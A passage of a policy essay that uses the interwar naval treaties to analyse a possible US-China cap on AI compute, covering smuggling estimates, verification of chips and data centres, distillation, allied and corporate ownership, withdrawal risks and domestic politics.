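A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, but attachés in Tokyo still underestimated the *Yamato* class by almost 20,000 tons. Chips are small and numerous, and people smuggle them. Epoch's estimate of smuggling has a wide range because nobody knows what share the authorities and journalists have detected, and Epoch allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Its two methods, one based on chips that leave legal supply chains and the other on sellers inside China, gave medians of 530,000 and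 700,000 H100-equivalents.

This uncertainty would matter most under a low ceiling. Epoch's range spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is 65 per cent of a 2-million ceiling, 15 per cent of an 8.5-million ceiling and 9 per cent of a 15-million one. For comparison, one *Yamato* exceeded the old limit on a single ship by 29,000 tons, or 9 per cent of Japan's total capital-ship allowance. A ceiling at China's level would require the largest American cuts and be the hardest to verify in China.

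Large data centres are easier to find. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public sources to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028. The estimate relies partly on visible cooling equipment, which shows how much power the chips can use, and a careful government could mislead analysts who use this method.

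*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips before they left. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, it also helps that advanced training needs thousands of expensive chips, because a few hundred hidden ones would do little harm. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) draws its taxonomy of verification methods from literature that covers chips that report their own location and limits built into the hardware. Unlike the naval treaties, a compute cap would need inspectors, in private American data centres as well as Chinese ones.

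Any unit of measurement also gives designers a reason to work around it, as the "standard ton" did by leaving out fuel. The H100-equivalent counts peak operations but leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which affect how well a chip runs finished models. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute in the standard unit grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per counted unit therefore rose about 1.8-fold. The unit may also overstate Chinese computing power, because Epoch warns that the real performance of Huawei's chips may not match their rated speeds.

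### Gains that a hardware cap would miss

Japan tried to make up for smaller numbers with better ships. Chinese AI companies have similarly gotten more out of fewer chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, despite the 16-fold difference in compute.

The Institute for Progress attributes roughly half of the disappearance of the expected gap to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. By the formula for the lead, halving a 13-month gap is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they depend on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that American companies are making distillation harder, and that this and the rental rule could widen the gap to an estimated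 nine months.

Distillation helps a country follow but not overtake, since it needs a stronger model to copy. It would still matter a great deal under an equal ceiling, because the United States would have given up its advantage in hardware while Chinese companies could still copy part of its advantage in software. The agreement would also make research secrets more valuable to both sides. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese laboratories will respond to the new rental rule by stealing more model designs and research from American ones, and a cap could tempt both sides to do the same. An agreement on hardware would slow the growth of AI capability but not stop it.

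### Allies and private companies

A compute cap would raise a harder version of the question of how to count the British Commonwealth's fleets, because a single chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from another and work for a customer in a third. Each rule for counting would suit somebody:

- Counting by location would leave out the compute that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia. ChinaTalk found that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor held about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants.
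- Counting by ownership would assign much of that compute to the companies that run the data centres. It would also leave the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic with almost nothing, because they rent nearly all their chips.
- Counting by use would be fairest but hardest to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five leading developers so far.

America's allies would matter as much. By rough totals for 2025, about 3 million H100-equivalents were outside both countries, more than China's stock. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) think the democracies should build AI infrastructure together and have a narrow window to pull ahead. If the democracies built together, Beijing would be unlikely to accept a cap on the United States that left America's partners free to build. A shared ceiling for the whole coalition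 would raise a fear like Parr's in 1935, that cuts to the Empire's fleet would leave New Zealand without protection.

In 1922 governments scrapped warships they owned, but private companies own most of the chips in the United States. Google alone had two and a half times the compute that the lowest of the three ceilings would allow the whole country. Congress would have to divide the national allowance among companies, and perhaps compensate them. The Chinese companies in Epoch's count are not state-owned as a group either, though their government has more power to direct them.

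### How a party could leave

The Washington treaty required two years' notice of termination, less time than it took to build a battleship. But at the present growth rate, annual chip output rises about sixfold in two years, so a country that gave the same notice under a limit on computing power could face rivals with many more new chips by the time the notice expired.

Preparation during the notice period would also be hard to stop. A country could put up data centres without chips, build power stations or store chips in warehouses, much as Japan did early design work on *Yamato*. A count of working chips could easily miss such a reserve. Epoch's ownership figures, for example, leave out unsold stock held by Nvidia and other manufacturers. To prevent a sudden departure, a treaty would have to limit the reserves and the factories too.

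A return to unlimited building would favour the United States, as it did in 1937. American companies spend more than seven times as much as Chinese ones, and nothing suggests that China could win an unrestricted race soon. A Chinese strategist could therefore conclude, as Japan's Treaty Faction did in 1928, that China would gain by keeping the stronger industrial power under limits. But a government that expects to fall further behind may instead prefer to act early, as Japan's leaders argued in November 1941 and as China does in the scenario where it threatens war over an American lead.

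### Opponents at home

The most effective opponents of naval limits were on the naval staff of Japan, the weaker power, whereas the most visible opposition to AI limits comes from the president of the United States, the stronger one. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that "every month counts" because China was only six to nine months behind.

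American officials also disagree about China. According to ChinaTalk, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule after long delays at the Commerce Department, which has to enforce it. Trump had put off tougher limits on chips before his trip to China, and told reporters that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". Others think he concedes too much to China. The Institute for Progress argues that while chips are scarce, the United States loses more computing power from every H200 it exports than China gains. People who oppose such sales would also oppose a treaty that let China increase its computing power several times over.

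Political conflict inside China is harder to see. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions in Washington and want to protect their relationship with the president. Craigie similarly hoped in 1934 that patience would help the moderates in Tokyo. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem while both men are in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and a compute treaty would have to last longer. Matsudaira's assurances show how little a friendly negotiator can promise for his successors.

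### Two ways to read a demand for parity

If China insisted on the same compute limit as the United States before accepting a cap, the naval case would support two opposite answers. Both are inferences, because China has made no such demand.

Refusing equal limits could mean losing the treaty. Britain and the United States could accept that in 1936 because they expected to win a building race, and the United States could expect to win one in compute. But the reason for a compute cap would be different. The drafts by AI researchers are based on the assumption that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, so winning the race would not bring safety. An American government that believed this would lose much less from an equal ceiling than from having none, especially while China lacked the chips to reach it.

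A concession could also help a rival that had already decided to leave, as Japan had before the London talks began. A Chinese government with the same aim could use an equal ceiling to obtain chips that export controls now deny it, learn what it could from American models, and give notice of withdrawal once it was close to the limit. By then the Americans would have removed up to 87 per cent of their compute or stopped expanding, and their companies would have lost years of investment. Their greater industrial capacity would help them recover, but they could not easily return to their earlier position.

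The level of the ceiling determines which danger is greater. If it were set at China's present level, the United States would have to make nearly all the cuts immediately, and China could keep its gains even if it left the agreement soon afterwards. If it were set at the present American level, neither country would have to remove any computing power, and China would need years to reach the limit. The risk to the United States would then depend mostly on chip sales, which it controls. It could agree to equal limits and release chips gradually, provided that China accepted inspections and kept to the limits. Beijing might object, as Matsudaira did in 1934, that this was "shadow without substance". If it accepted, the inspectors would learn far more about Chinese computing power than outsiders know now.
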